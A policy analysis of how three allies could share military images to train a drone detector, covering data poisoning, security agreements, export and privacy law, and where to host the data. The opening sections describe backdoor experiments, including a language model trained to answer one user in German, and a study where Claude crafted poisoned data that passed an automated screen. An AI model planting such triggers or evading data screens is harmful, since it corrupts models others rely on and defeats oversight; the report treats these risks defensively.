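One of their experiments used a small image classifier that reads handwritten digits. The researchers took 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, put a white patch in the corner of each and labelled them all "7". After training on these and some correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier read 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. Without the patch, the classifier almost never made the mistake.

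This is because the poisoned pictures alone were ambiguous. The patch always appeared with a digit from 0 to 4, so the classifier could connect the answer "7" with those digits, the patch or both. The clean pictures showed the same digits with their correct labels, so only the patch predicted "7".

The effect was stronger in a language model. Clarke and colleagues instructed a copy of the model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, all addressed to a user called Michael. They then trained the model on these lists, which contained no German. When trained on these lists alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

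They propose a simple formula for how much of the poisoned behaviour appears when the model meets the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n<sub>p</sub> + c/(a + q n<sub>c</sub>))

Here n<sub>p</sub> is the number of poisoned examples, n<sub>c</sub> is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how difficult it is to train the model to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises L to 0.76. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03. The number of poisoned examples also limits L. With only 250 of them, L cannot rise above 0.14, however much clean data there is.

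The pattern matters to the allies, although these constants do not describe a drone detector. Suppose an intruder has marked and mislabelled every picture that C holds of one type of drone. A trial model trained only on C's images might connect the false label with that type of drone rather than with the mark. Adding A's unmarked, correctly labelled pictures of the same type would then teach the shared detector to connect the false label with the mark. An inspection of C's share alone could miss this problem, so the allies also need to check the combined pool.

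The evidence comes from one small classifier and two small language models, and the researchers built the poisoned data themselves. In the digit experiment, the patch worked almost every time on the digits 0 to 4 before they added clean data. The clean pictures mainly spread the effect to digits that the poisoned data did not cover. One of the language models learned the behaviour without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples.

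Inspecting items one at a time can fail against an attacker who gets enough attempts. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude model write training data that would pass an automated screen but make a small research model misbehave. Claude succeeded after enough attempts. The researchers deliberately favoured the attacker by letting Claude practise against the screen, which is one of several defences Anthropic uses, and they never deployed the resulting models. An insider with unlimited use of the allies' own screening software would have a similar advantage.

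### When the enemy controls what the camera sees

With military data, unlike most civilian data, the enemy decides part of what the cameras record. The images can therefore mislead the detector even when the camera, the network and the analysts are all trustworthy. Liezenga and colleagues point out that an adversary might attach patches to vehicles or buildings that it expects the other side to film. The hash of such an image would still match, because a hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the hash was computed.

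Liezenga and colleagues changed the labels directly in their experiment. An enemy that stages a scene cannot do that, and would have to mislead the people or machines that assign the labels. If analysts mistake a cheap decoy for a real drone, they will label it "drone", and the detector will learn the decoy's features. If the allies label camera images automatically by matching them with radar tracks, a spoofed radar signal could attach the label "drone" to a picture of empty sky.

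Correctly labelled pictures can also harm a model. Suppose 250 of the pool's 300 pictures of a certain drone show it with an orange tail, because the enemy flew it that way near the border for a month. The detector may learn to look for orange tails, and its score may drop when the enemy repaints the drone. This might happen by accident, since armies repaint equipment for ordinary reasons, and the allies might never find out whether it was deliberate. In either case, a large share of pictures from one place and a few days would be a warning sign.

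How well staging works in practice is unknown. Liezenga and colleagues raise the possibility but tested only patches they added by computer. None of the studies discussed here documents the poisoning of a military system in service, and Banerjee and Aarne treat backdoored weapons as hypothetical. The lack of documented cases is somewhat reassuring, but a successful backdoor would be hard to notice, and a government that found one might well keep it secret.

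Deceiving a detector that is already in use is a different kind of attack, usually called evasion. A decoy on a hilltop may fool the detector, but it does not change the weights, so the detector will work as before once the decoy is gone. Poisoning changes the weights, so the error recurs whenever the detector processes the same kind of image, even for allies whose forces never saw the decoy.

Evasion can turn into poisoning if the allies reuse operational video for training. Suppose the detector mistakes 250 decoys for drones in one week. If the allies save those images with the detector's outputs as labels, the next version will learn from 250 mislabeled images and make the same mistake with more confidence. To prevent this, the allies can use the detector's outputs as labels only after an analyst has confirmed them with separate evidence, such as a recovered wreck or a recording from another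 type of sensor.

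## Agreeing who may use the data and for what

A, B and C can use encryption and access logs to limit what each can do with the others' images, but they first have to agree on what each may do. Much of the law they need already exists. It was written for documents, weapons and customer records, so it doesn't fully cover trained models.

### Security agreements and originator control

Negotiators usually start with a general security agreement, in which governments promise to protect any classified information they receive from each other. The agreement does not oblige them to share anything. Before signing one, the United States assesses whether the partner's security is good enough to keep that promise. NATO countries have a joint version, the *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty* (1997), which entered into force in August 1998. Without it, 32 countries would need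 496 separate agreements to cover every pair.

A narrower agreement then covers a particular weapon or project. *Sample Text for a Program-Specific Security Agreement*, from DSCA, the Pentagon agency that manages arms sales to allies, sets out typical terms. The recipient must protect the information at least as strictly as its own secrets and use it only for the purpose the supplier provided it for. The recipient also needs the supplier's written consent before passing anything to a third country, or to a company that someone from a third country owns or controls. This requirement writes originator control into the agreement. If C wants to hire a foreign-owned labelling company in its own capital, it has to ask A and B first.

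Releasability markings apply these decisions to individual items, for instance "Secret, releasable to A and B". An older instruction from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff makes originators responsible for release and tells them to consider it while they are still drafting. The same habit would save A a lot of work. At ten seconds an image, reviewing 600,000 stored images would take almost 1,700 hours, whereas A could mark new ones in batches by camera and location. (Machine-readable markings also let software enforce the decision.)

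### Export licences

A government's decision to share data does not by itself give its contractors permission to export it. The American arms export rules, known as ITAR, cover software and technical data as well as weapons, so they may apply to infrared recordings or a detector's weights, depending on what the recordings or weights reveal.

Australia, Britain and the United States have removed part of this barrier for AUKUS. The State Department's final rule in the Federal Register lets approved users transfer defence items and services among themselves within the three countries' territory without a licence. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the rule took effect on 30 December 2025. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), says the rule adds British and Australian national government departments to the approved users, but exporters must still check before each transfer that the recipient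 remains on the official list. A separate list excludes certain technologies.

The territorial limit is awkward for data because a British engineer who opens a file in Estonia takes it outside the three countries. KPMG (2025) describes another exemption for some transfers that support the three countries' armed forces, which might cover that engineer. Neither exemption solves the AUKUS partners' problem with accrediting each other's systems.

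### Personal data and civilian suppliers

Drone video can show faces, number plates and homes. The EU's main privacy law, the GDPR, does not apply to national security activities that fall outside EU law, so defence ministries often handle such video under national rules. Their suppliers cannot assume the same exception covers them. A labelling company's staff records, for example, remain ordinary personal data even if the staff label military images.

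European suppliers can send personal data to American companies that have joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that the framework had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026 and remained valid. But the European Court of Justice struck down both of its predecessors, in 2015 and 2020, because American surveillance practices did not meet EU standards. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) reports that the current framework survived its first court test in September 2025 and that the French politician Philippe Latombe appealed the following month. The court has not yet ruled.

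A second threat to the framework came in June 2026, when the US Supreme Court upheld the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC is the consumer regulator that enforces the framework. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, by the privacy group noyb, argues that the ruling destroys the independent oversight that EU law demands, and counts 259 references to the FTC in the European Commission's decision approving the framework. Duball reports that American and European officials told a conference in November that the ruling had no practical effect on the framework. They have an obvious interest in saying so, though they are right that suppliers can use other tools, such as standard contractual clauses. A cautious supplier would have those clauses ready, but they would not change American surveillance law, which the EU's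 Court of Justice objected to in 2015 and 2020.

In 2022, the EU and the members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a declaration on government access to personal data that companies hold. It sets out seven principles, including a legal basis for access, oversight and redress. The declaration is a political commitment that no court enforces, so a supplier can cite it when assessing another country's safeguards but cannot use it to refuse a demand. Chatham House suggests that NATO could draw on the OECD's related principles, called "data free flow with trust", as it expands its guidance on sharing.

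The United States also restricts transfers that could give six "countries of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela) access to Americans' sensitive data. *Data Security*, the Justice Department's official page on the rule (28 CFR Part 202), calls the restrictions "effectively export controls". The whole rule has applied since October 2025, according to *Act before the notice arrives* (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, 2026). The rule covers most personal data only above a certain volume, but it covers precise location data from designated sensitive areas and personal data linked to US government employees in any amount, even with names removed. Civil penalties can reach $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and deliberate violations can lead to 20 years in prison.

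The rule affects sales to allies too. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Other prohibited data-brokerage transactions involving potential onward transfer to countries of concern*, an American company that sells such data to a European one must contractually forbid its resale to countries of concern and report any suspected breach within 14 days. Work under a US government contract is exempt, but only to the extent that the contract covers it. In one example in the Code of Federal Regulations, a federal grant pays only for a research institution's equipment, so the institution's deal with a foreign laboratory is not exempt. A defence supplier that reuses military footage in a commercial product could also fall outside the exemption. The University of Washington's *Exempt Data Transactions* explains that transfers are also exempt if an international agreement requires or authorises them.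 This is a reason for A, B and C to put their sharing in a formal agreement.

This rule may not cover pictures that show only drones. Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that Washington has concentrated on chips while American data companies sell training data to Chinese AI laboratories, and that existing law could stop these sales. Until governments close this gap, the allies need to forbid resale in every supplier's contract. None of these regimes prevents a court from ordering a cloud company to hand over data, for example under the American CLOUD Act, so this risk also affects the choice of host.

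### What an AI agreement has to add

DSCA's model agreement covers information that one party "provided or generated" in connection with a sale. A lawyer could argue that this includes a trained detector. But the agreement requires consent from whoever provided the information, and the detector was trained on images from all three allies. A, B and C therefore have to specify whose consent is needed.

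They also need to define the purpose narrowly. If they write "training military AI", B may use the pool to guide interceptor missiles, identify people in the background or study the limits of A's cameras. "Detecting drones" rules out all of these. But B must then ask permission for each new use, and A may take months to answer, so the agreement should set a deadline for replies.

Rights in the trained model are harder to divide. The allies could allocate them by number of images, with 60% to A, 30% to B and 10% to C, but percentages make sense only for money, because C needs the whole detector to protect its border. It would be simpler to give each ally the right to use the model for its own defence and to apply percentages only to any income from sales. C's snow images probably provide more than a tenth of the pool's value, although A might object that it is giving C a great deal for 100,000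 images.

The restrictions on use and onward transfer should cover any model that starts from the shared weights or learns from the shared detector's answers. B could run its own new images through the shared detector, save the answers as labels and train a second detector on them. The second detector would contain no files from A or C and none of the original weights, but it would have learned from both countries' data. A ban on passing the weights to a fourth country would not stop B from selling the second detector.

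For audits, DSCA's text requires the recipient to inspect its facilities periodically and lets the other party's security officials visit "when mutually convenient". Visitors can check locks and passes, but they cannot see which images went into a model. Auditors also need training records that link each version of the detector to its data, and the right to see those records on short notice. The American bulk data rule is a stricter precedent. Anderson and colleagues explain that it requires a yearly independent audit and records kept for at least ten years for certain transactions that might give people or companies linked to countries of concern access to data.

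DSCA's text has a similar gap on incident notices. It requires each party to report actual or possible losses of classified information, but it sets no deadline and doesn't cover false labels. An ally that discovers mislabelled images should have to report them, even if nobody stole anything, and list the models that used them. The 14 days that the American rule allows for reporting resale would be too long, because allies that retrain every week could release two more faulty versions before anyone warned them.

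Ordinary agreements handle a member's departure least well. DSCA's text stays in force for as long as the recipient holds the supplier's classified information, which works for paper files, which the recipient can return or destroy. But a model can retain traces of its training images, so the duty to protect those images has to last as long as the model. The allies also need to decide in advance whether the remaining members may keep using the current detector while they train a replacement, and for how long. If C left, it would want a short period because it could no longer influence how the others use the detector. A and B would want a long one because switching the detector off could leave their troops without warnings.

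### Should a model be as secret as its training data?

The NSA and its partner agencies wrote their 2025 guidance mainly for organisations that use AI in daily work, including owners of national security systems. Their general rule is that outputs take the classification of the inputs, which they explicitly prefer to a separate set of safeguards for outputs. Staff can apply this rule without understanding how the model works, and it protects the source if the model turns out to reveal more than its developers thought.

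The cost appears when many soldiers need the result. Suppose 60,000 of A's images come from a secret infrared camera. A detector trained on all million images would be secret, and perhaps only 100 of the allies' 1,000 guard posts have the cleared staff and devices to use it. The allies could also train a common detector on the other 940,000 images and give it to every post. If each post faces one drone, and the secret detector catches 95% of drones and the common one 90%, the results are:

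- Secret detector only: 0.95 × 100 = 95 drones.
- Common detector only: 0.90 × 1,000 = 900 drones.
- Secret detector where possible, common detector elsewhere: 95 + 0.90 × 900 = 905 drones.

A common detector that caught only one drone in ten would still find more drones than the secret detector alone, because ten times as many posts could use it. These figures leave out the lasting harm if the enemy learns the camera's limits, but they give the allies a reason to train a detector without the most secret images before accepting a secret one that few posts can use.

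A warning also reveals much less than the weights do. "Drone, two kilometres north-east" is out of date within minutes and reveals little to an enemy about the camera, although a long series of warnings could reveal its range. NATO's directive on information security already makes a similar distinction for documents. It states that a document need not take the classification of those it refers to, and encourages authors to put sensitive details in appendices so that the main text can be shared more widely. The allies could do the same by removing the image, exact score and sensor name from each warning. A French unit like the one in Estonia could then receive a radar warning without seeing how the radar produced it.

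A document's author can see what it contains, but weights may contain hidden data, so the NATO directive does not show that they are safe to downgrade. The American bulk data rule addresses this problem. An example in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions* (2025) concerns a chatbot that can reproduce health data from its training. A company that licenses the chatbot to a banned customer is treated as having transferred the health data if it knew, or should have known, that users could extract it. By the same reasoning, A should ask testers to try to recover images from the common detector before C receives its weights. If the testers fail, A has some reassurance but no proof, because C may later have better methods of extracting the images.

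The general rule can also set the classification too low. A detector trained on a million individually harmless pictures may make errors that show which drones the allies cannot recognise. The allies should treat the inputs' classification as a starting point, then raise or lower it according to what the weights or warnings reveal.

### Small groups, large groups and tiers

A small group can share deeply because its members know each other's security and can agree quickly. If each contributor independently approves 90% of release requests, three contributors will all approve 73% of them, but 32 will all approve only 3.4%. A small group also gives thieves fewer places to attack. If only A and B hold full copies of the pool, the yearly risk of losing it falls from 15.3% to 5.9%.

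But excluding C would also hurt A and B. Suppose a quarter of hostile drones fly over snow, and the detector catches 90% of all drones if it is trained with C's images. Without them, it still catches 90% elsewhere but only 60% over snow. Excluding C then lowers the overall rate from 90% to 82.5%, so the detector misses 75 more drones in every thousand. C would have to build a detector from 100,000 images or buy one, perhaps from a supplier that A distrusts. C's soldiers might also miss drones that later cross into A or B. And A and B can reduce the theft risk just as much by denying C a full copy.

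A large group with shallow access would spread warnings widely and might collect images from more landscapes. Chatham House favours a NATO-wide approach because separate national strategies could fragment the alliance's systems. But each country in a large group will contribute only what it would show to the member it trusts least. If A holds back all its infrared images for that reason, the group may collect a million ordinary pictures and still train only a mediocre detector.

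Tiers let the allies share some things widely and others with only a few. American export policy already works this way. Britain and Australia can use the AUKUS exemption, while a faster licensing process also covers Canada, according to KPMG. In the drone case, A and B could share the secret infrared images, all three could share the common detector, and other allies could receive warnings. The allies would have to train, test and update two detectors, and choose a tier for every new item. C would also depend on images that it cannot inspect, so it could not easily tell whether A had mislabelled any. An ally in a lower tier is more likely to accept this arrangement if it knows what would move it up, such as passing a security inspection.

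Tiers look like the best choice for A, B and C because they keep the snow images in the pool without exposing A's camera to C. If C later raised its security to A's level, the case for a separate tier would be much weaker.

### Draft terms for A, B and C

| Item | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's 60,000 secret images | Owns them | May use them to train the secret detector | No access |
| A's other 540,000 images | Owns them | May view them on the host | May use them in approved training, but not view them |
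| B's and C's 400,000 images | May view them on the host | May view them on the host | May view them on the host |
| Secret detector's weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Common detector's weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, after A's tests |
| Warnings from either detector | Yes | Yes | Yes, without images, scores or sensor names |

The main terms might read as follows:

1. The allies may use the shared images and detectors only to detect drones. An ally that wants to guide a weapon with them needs written consent from the other two, who must answer within 30 days.
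2. Each ally may use the common detector for its own defence without payment, however many images it supplied.
3. The common detector starts at the highest classification of any image used to train it. The allies may lower this only after joint tests and with the written consent of every contributor.
4. No ally may pass on images, weights or any model that learned from them without the written consent of every contributor. An annex names the countries that may receive warnings without further consent.
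5. C may appoint an inspector, whom A must approve, to check random samples of A's images and report the share of wrong labels to C. C may also test every new version on images that A and B have never seen.
6. Each ally must report a suspected theft, false label or altered image within 24 hours, and list the affected models within seven days.
7. Each ally may see who has searched its images and which models used them. An independent auditor checks these records every year.
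8. An ally may leave with 90 days' notice, and new training on its images stops on the day it gives notice. The others may use existing detectors for up to 12 more months, and must protect them until they have destroyed every copy.

C may object most to the fifth term, since A could reject every inspector C proposes. To prevent this, the allies could agree on a list of five acceptable inspectors before they sign. A's problem is that once C holds the common detector's weights, A cannot reliably tell whether C's engineers are trying to recover A's images from them. A ban on such attempts would still be worth having, but when A decides which images to leave out of the common detector, it should assume that someone in C may try.

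## Choosing where the data is held and whose law reaches it

Under the draft terms, A, B and C use a shared host to view each other's images and train models on them. Putting the host in a government building on one ally's territory would address only some of the risks. A foreign court may still have power over the company that runs the machines, a foreign government may be able to stop the machines' software updates, and an enemy can bomb the building.

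For most allies, the foreign government that matters here is the American one. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposed regulation, reports that three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, while EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. Suppose, then, that the three allies do not include the United States but American companies bid to host the pool.

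### How an American order reaches data abroad

Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to hand over emails that it stored in Ireland. Under the Act, the location of the data makes no difference. Suppose C keeps its images with an American company in a data centre in C's own capital, and American prosecutors suspect one of C's contractors of smuggling drone parts. An order would work like this:

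1. The prosecutors ask an American judge for a warrant, and show probable cause to believe that the contractor's cloud account contains evidence of a crime.
2. They serve the warrant on the company in the United States. They do not need the consent of C's courts or the help of its police.
3. The company must produce any data covered by the warrant that is in its "possession, custody, or control", in whatever country it keeps it.
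4. The judge can forbid the company to tell C.
5. The company's engineers copy the files over the network, and nobody sets foot in the data centre.

Setting up a local subsidiary may not put data beyond the Act's reach, because an American court could find that the parent company controls the subsidiary's files. A European company that does enough business in the United States may also fall under the Act.

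The company can challenge the warrant. The Act gives C no such right, though C could protest through its diplomats if it found out in time. The company has 14 days to ask the court to cancel or narrow the warrant. It must reasonably believe that the customer is not American and does not live in the United States, and that handing over the data could break the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. Even then, the court weighs both countries' interests and may enforce the warrant. If C has no agreement, the company can still appeal to comity, an older principle under which courts take account of conflicts with foreign law, but the outcome is hard to predict.

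Criminal investigators are unlikely to seek a warrant for pictures of drones over snow. American intelligence agencies have more reason to be interested in an ally's cameras, and they work under separate surveillance law, which Canada's government considered the main risk to its own data.

### What customer-held keys can prevent

If C encrypts its images before uploading them and keeps the keys on its own servers, the company can hand over only encrypted files, account records, file sizes and access times. The CLOUD Act does not require a company to decrypt files it cannot read. Customer-held keys therefore work well for storage and backups.

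They work less well for training, because the detector cannot learn from scrambled pictures. If training goes through a million pictures 100 times, the machines handle a readable picture 100 million times. Each time, the picture sits in the memory of a computer whose software the company maintains, so the company or one of its engineers might be able to copy it.

Keys also don't stop the company from locking C's account, which would leave C unable to reach its files. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* reports that on 12 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce barred all foreign nationals from using two of the most capable models of the American company Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding that it expected to resolve. The order concerned AI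 models rather than stored files, but if the allies had been using one of those models to label their images, the work would have stopped immediately.

### Four kinds of host

A's defence ministry could own a **national data centre** and run the machines with its own staff, so no foreign company would hold A's images. But B and C would be putting their images under a foreign government's law, and A could cut off their access.

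One remedy is for the host country to give the machines protections similar to those of an embassy. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed to such an arrangement in 2017 for copies of Estonian state data kept on servers in Luxembourg. A could promise B and C similar protections for their share of the pool, although it would still control physical access to the machines and their power supply.

**An American company's cloud with local controls.** AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes its European Sovereign Cloud as located entirely in the EU and physically and logically separate from its other data centres. This limits who can reach the data day to day, but AWS is still an American company. A joint venture also changes who owns the provider. Mondaq's example is S3NS, a subsidiary of the French company Thales that partners with Google.

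Companies sell all these arrangements as "sovereign". Breaking Defense's *Joint Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* quotes a finding by RUSI, a London think tank, that NATO countries interpret the word differently, which delays purchases and makes their systems harder to connect.

**A disconnected cloud on the customer's premises.** A company supplies the software and often the machines, but the system runs in a government building with no link to the internet or to the company, an arrangement called an air gap. The company has no copy of the data to hand over and cannot switch the service off remotely. Staff have to bring updates in by hand, and those updates can carry an attack. Breaking Defense cites the Stuxnet virus, which the United States and Israel allegedly smuggled into closed networks at Iranian nuclear sites on thumb drives.

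If the supplier's government stopped all deliveries, a disconnected cloud would keep running but gradually degrade. If the allies bought ten AI processors when they needed eight, and 5% failed each year, they would have about eight left after four years. Missing security updates would matter less than on a connected system, though malware on a thumb drive could still exploit the gaps.

In a federation of national clouds, each ally runs its own cloud, and common standards let approved users work across all of them. A proposed EU regulation would support such a scheme, the EuroCloud Federation, for civilian public bodies. No single government or company could shut down the whole system. However, an intruder who got into one ally's cloud might find a way into the others. The allies would also have to accept each other's security checks, which the AUKUS partners have not managed, and find a way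 to train a single model on data held in separate national clouds.

The need for computing power depends on the model. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) notes that simple AI models may not need a cloud, whereas large ones probably do. A detector trained on a million images, for example, does not need one of the world's largest data centres. If one processor can train on 500 images a second, it would take about 56 hours to go through the million images 100 times, and eight processors could finish in about seven hours. The images would take up only about 100 gigabytes.

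Public figures on cost are scarce. Computer Weekly's *Google wins multimillion-pound contract to supply sovereign cloud services to Nato* reports that Britain's Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million contract for Google's disconnected cloud in 2025. That price covers a ministry's needs, so it is little help in estimating the cost of hosting one detector. The ratings below are judgements about the drone case.

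| Host | Foreign legal reach | Risk of cut-off | Cost | AI computing power | Survival under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National data centre | Low for the host country, high for its partners | Low for the host country, higher for its partners | High | Limited to the chips the host owns | Poor with one site |
| American cloud with local controls | High, unless a local owner has real control | High | Low at first, then rises with use | Highest | Good if copies are in several countries |
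| Disconnected cloud | Low for the supplier's government | Medium, because it decays without supplies | High | Enough for a detector | Poor with one site, better with two |
| Federation of national clouds | Each ally's law reaches its own site | Low | Highest | Large in total but hard to combine | Best, if members keep copies for each other |

### When the data centre is a target

In 2026, Iran used drones to attack data centres in the Gulf. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) cites these attacks as an example of one country using force to limit another's AI capability, and lists electricity and water among the resources an adversary might target. The newest AI machines draw so much power that they need liquid cooling, so a strike on a substation or pumping station could stop them without hitting the data centre itself.

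This weakens the case for keeping everything at home. A national data centre has a fixed location that an enemy may learn. *Counting on the Cloud?* (Fiott and Calcara, 2025) describes how Ukraine moved sensitive government data to commercial cloud providers early in the war to keep it available while Russia was attacking the country's infrastructure. Ukraine accepted more dependence on foreign companies in return for a better chance that its records would survive. The Gulf strikes suggest that commercial data centres are not safe either, so keeping copies far apart helps.

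Suppose each site has a 20% chance of being destroyed in a war. Keeping copies in both A and B, rather than with a single host, cuts the allies' chance of losing the pool from 20% to 4% (0.2 × 0.2) if the strikes are independent. The true figure would probably be higher, because an enemy at war with A may well attack B in the same week. A second copy also helps much less if both sites share a power station.

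A second copy also gives thieves another target. If each site has a 4% yearly risk of a break-in, keeping readable copies at both raises the risk of theft to 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%. Encrypting the backup and keeping its keys elsewhere would bring the risk back to about 4%, because a thief who reached the backup would get only scrambled files. Backups are the best use the allies have for encryption keys, since a backup doesn't need to be readable until someone restores it.

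If the allies lost the host, guard posts that already hold the detector's weights could keep spotting drones, but the allies could not retrain the detector if the enemy changed its drones. By contrast, an hour's interruption to live radar data could leave troops blind.

### What NATO and its members have chosen

On 24 November 2025, Google Cloud (2025) announced that NATO's communications agency had chosen Google's disconnected cloud for the Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre (JATEC). At JATEC, in Bydgoszcz, Poland, NATO and Ukrainian staff study the war with Russia together. Breaking Defense infers from JATEC's mission that the centre will pass large amounts of Ukrainian combat data to NATO, which makes it the closest real case to a shared training pool.

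Under the agreement, the data stays under the agency's direct control and on NATO territory. The announcement refers to "classified workloads" without specifying the classification level. The contract's exact value and timetable are not public either.

Britain's contract for the same product covers secret work, according to The Stack's *Google follows MOD deal with air-gapped NATO cloud win*. In the United States, Google Cloud has authorisation for the product up to Top Secret. These national approvals do not determine what NATO may store on it. On 19 December 2025, the Australian Department of Defence (2025) also signed an agreement with Google for a disconnected cloud, citing better cooperation with international partners as one reason.

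AWS received a different kind of approval in September 2026, when it became the first cloud provider cleared to handle NATO Restricted information in all member states (Stanciuc, 2026, *AWS becomes the first cloud provider cleared for NATO Restricted work*). Restricted is the lowest of NATO's four classification levels. The approval does not cover Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, so A could not use it to justify storing its 60,000 secret images with AWS.

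Spain's National Cryptologic Centre assessed AWS against a NATO directive on public clouds, and NATO accepted the findings and shared them with its members. The approval covers 15 AWS regions (groups of data centres) in NATO countries. Only seven are in mainland Europe, so a customer that wants its data to stay in Europe must choose its region carefully. The approval does not change whose orders AWS must obey, and governments must still approve any system they build on AWS, but they no longer each have to assess AWS from scratch.

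| Arrangement | Date | Type of host | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO and Google, for JATEC | November 2025 | Disconnected cloud | "Classified", no level named |
| British Ministry of Defence and Google | September 2025 | Disconnected cloud | Secret |
| NATO's approval of AWS | September 2026 | AWS regions in NATO countries | NATO Restricted |
| EU's proposed cloud rules | June 2026 | Four levels of independence | None, because the levels measure foreign control |

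NATO's communications agency has also agreed to move some of its most important systems to the American company Oracle, Computer Weekly reports. These choices suggest that NATO governments are willing to use American technology for classified work, but prefer to keep it disconnected from outside networks.

### The EU's proposed rules

The Commission has so far applied its sovereignty levels to its own purchases. On 3 June 2026, it proposed a law that would set levels for the whole public sector. These use a new scale, which runs from 1 to 4. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) sets out the main requirements:

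- Level 1: The provider keeps its infrastructure and its customers' data in the EU.
- Level 2: The staff who run the service are in the EU too. A foreign-controlled provider must prevent foreign access to the data and avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls.
- Level 3: Owners in the EU control the provider, or owners in a country that the Commission has recognised. Such a country must not be able to force providers to disrupt their service.
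- Level 4: Owners in the EU control the provider, with no exceptions, and the provider controls all its software.

Mondaq gives the Commission's working estimates that about 70% of public-sector work would need only level 1, around a fifth level 2 and about 1% level 4. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* places defence at level 4. American companies could generally offer level 1, and level 2 if they showed that no foreign government could interfere, but the Commission's assessment rules them out of levels 3 and 4, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. Technical safeguards do not change a company's ownership or exempt it from the CLOUD Act.

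None of this is law yet. The European Parliamentary Research Service listed the proposal as in progress on 18 November 2026, and Mondaq expects no adoption before 2027. Level 2 would also require a certificate from an EU scheme that does not exist yet.

Critics disagree about whether the proposal goes too far. Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, presents the view of CCIA, a technology industry association, that the proposal discriminates against foreign companies. Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expect it to change too little, because level 2 would still admit American companies' "sovereign" clouds. They also point out that the rules cover software but not hardware. This matters for defence because a level 4 service could run entirely on American-designed chips, and the US government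 could stop the supply of new ones.

### Should Europe rely on American clouds?

ICDS argued in November 2026 that European allies must be able to use AI in defence without the United States, especially the advanced models that would coordinate operations across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. The cut-off in June lends some support to this argument. An army that plans its operations with a foreign model could lose access to it during a crisis, when there is no time to find another.

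The usual reply is that Europe has no substitute for American infrastructure. Europe imports over 80% of its digital services, infrastructure and intellectual property, mainly from the United States (Blancato, 2026, *EU Tech Sovereignty Package*). In June 2025, Chatham House called a NATO-wide approach "currently the only viable option" for protecting allies' sovereignty and resilience, because European countries could not leave American infrastructure quickly even if they wanted to. Chatham House's position is compatible with what ICDS wants in the long run, and they differ mainly over what to pay for now. Chatham House was writing a year before Washington cut off the two models.

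A NATO-wide approach can also be slow. In July 2026, a Romanian commander said NATO was behind some of its own members in adopting cloud technology (Hill, 2026, *Nato struggle to keep up with allies' cloud adoption*). A, B and C could wait a long time for NATO to offer them a host.

Fiott and Calcara propose a compromise in which NATO would connect national and commercial clouds from several providers under shared standards. This would limit the damage if any one company failed, though they accept that more connections could also create more weak points. Microsoft supported their study and could benefit from such an arrangement, though that does not make the argument wrong. Using Amazon, Google and Microsoft together protects a customer if one of them fails, but all three answer to the American government. The mixture would therefore need a provider outside American control that could take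 over the essential work.

Supporters of American providers say these companies are more capable and more secure. AWS argues that NATO's operations require computing at a scale only the largest clouds offer. AWS's *New report* promotes a RUSI study, which AWS supported, on four European countries that use such clouds for defence. In *NATO's thumbs-up for AWS shows Europe still needs America*, Tucker (2026) also interprets the September approval as evidence in favour of American providers.

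The claim about capability is hard to dispute for very large models, and Ukraine's experience shows that commercial clouds can help a country under attack. The claim about security is weaker. A large company can afford more security specialists than C can, but Microsoft used engineers in China on Pentagon systems for nearly a decade. The AWS approval shows that its services met NATO's requirements for Restricted information, but it does not show that they are the safest place for an ally's secrets.

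### A host for A, B and C

The best choice for the three allies is a disconnected cloud in A's military data centre, with an encrypted backup in B. A has the strongest security and the most images to lose. The detector needs only about eight processors, so the allies lose little by not using a giant data centre. With the backup, B and C would still have the data if a missile hit A's data centre or if they fell out with A.

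The contract with the supplier matters as much as the location of the building. The allies should buy the machines, with spares, and insist on software licences that keep working without contact with the supplier. The supplier's staff should not take diagnostic files away, because an American order could force the company to hand over any file it holds in the United States. B should test the backup twice a year by restoring it. Opening the backup should require keys from any two allies, and opening A's 60,000 secret images should also require A's consent.

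This leaves B and C more dependent on A than they may like, because A could still switch off the host, and restoring the backup might take days. If A refused to let staff from B and C work in its data centre and check the logs, the allies would do better with a federation in which each kept its own images, despite the extra cost and the risk from C's weaker security.

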